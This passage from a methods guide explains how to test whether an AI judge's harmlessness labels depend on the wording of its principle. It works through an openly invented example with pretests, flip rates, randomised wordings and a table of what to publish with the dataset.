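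For a judge that produces labels, a short rule with a one-sentence reason is probably the best starting point. A developer can test whether the reason helps by running two wordings of the rule, each with and without the reason. If the excess flip rate is 5 points without the reason and 2 with it, the reason has made the labels depend less on the rule's phrasing. The reason may also change what the judge prefers, so the developer should check that the new labels are better, not just more stable.

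### A plan for the harmlessness principle

Suppose a developer needs labels for 50,000 pairs of responses and starts with the instruction "choose the less harmful response". The results in this example are invented.

The developer writes five alternatives to "choose the more harmless response" and rejects two before testing. "Choose the response less likely to cause harm" leaves out how serious the harm would be, and "choose the safer response" could favour a refusal. The developer then tests the original wording and the three remaining alternatives, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

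A pretest on 150 pairs, with both answer orders and two runs of each, takes 2,400 calls. The judge's verdict depends on the wording in 24 pairs, and in 15 of these, one response refuses while the other gives safe advice. The developer decides that a refusal shouldn't win such a comparison and adds a sentence to every version: "A refusal is not less harmful than an answer that does no harm." To test the added sentence, the developer inserts a dangerous mistake into the safe advice and checks that the judge now prefers the refusal. Pairs in which neither response does harm go to a separate judge of helpfulness, because this principle gives no reason to choose between them.

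The developer next runs a test on 2,000 new pairs, since the wording may now suit the pairs already read. The developer decides beforehand to use a single wording only if the 95% interval for the net shift lies entirely between −2 and 2 points. The judge labels every pair twice under "less harmful" and twice under "more harmless". The interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2, so the developer keeps all four wordings and draws one at random for each of the 50,000 pairs. People also check the 160 labels that changed between the two wordings, which takes about 28 hours if one person judges each pair.

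Randomly assigning wordings to pairs makes the labelling a split-ballot experiment without requiring extra labels. Each wording is used to label about 12,500 pairs. If cautious responses win about half of them, the difference between two wordings has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.8 points. If one wording gives clearly different results, the developer can relabel the pairs labelled with it before training.

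The developer should publish the following record with the dataset.

| What to publish | Entry in this example |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The complete judge prompt in all four versions, including the answer format |
| Alternatives tried | The two rejected wordings, the text before the repair and the reason for each change |
| Judge | Model version, temperature and dates of the calls |
| Test data | 2,000 pairs from the pipeline, none of them from the pretest |
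| Repeat baseline | 100 ÷ 2,000 = 5%, averaged over both wordings |
| Excess flip rate | 160 ÷ 2,000 − 5% = 3 points |
| Net shift | (90 − 70) ÷ 2,000 = 1 point towards caution, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.2 |
| Missing verdicts | Refusals and unreadable replies, counted separately for each wording |
| Use in labelling | One of four wordings at random for each pair, recorded beside the label |

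Listing every wording tried matters because a developer who tests ten pairs and reports only the most stable pair will make the judge look steadier than it is. Recording the wording beside each label lets other researchers calculate the net shift for kinds of response that the developer didn't think to examine.
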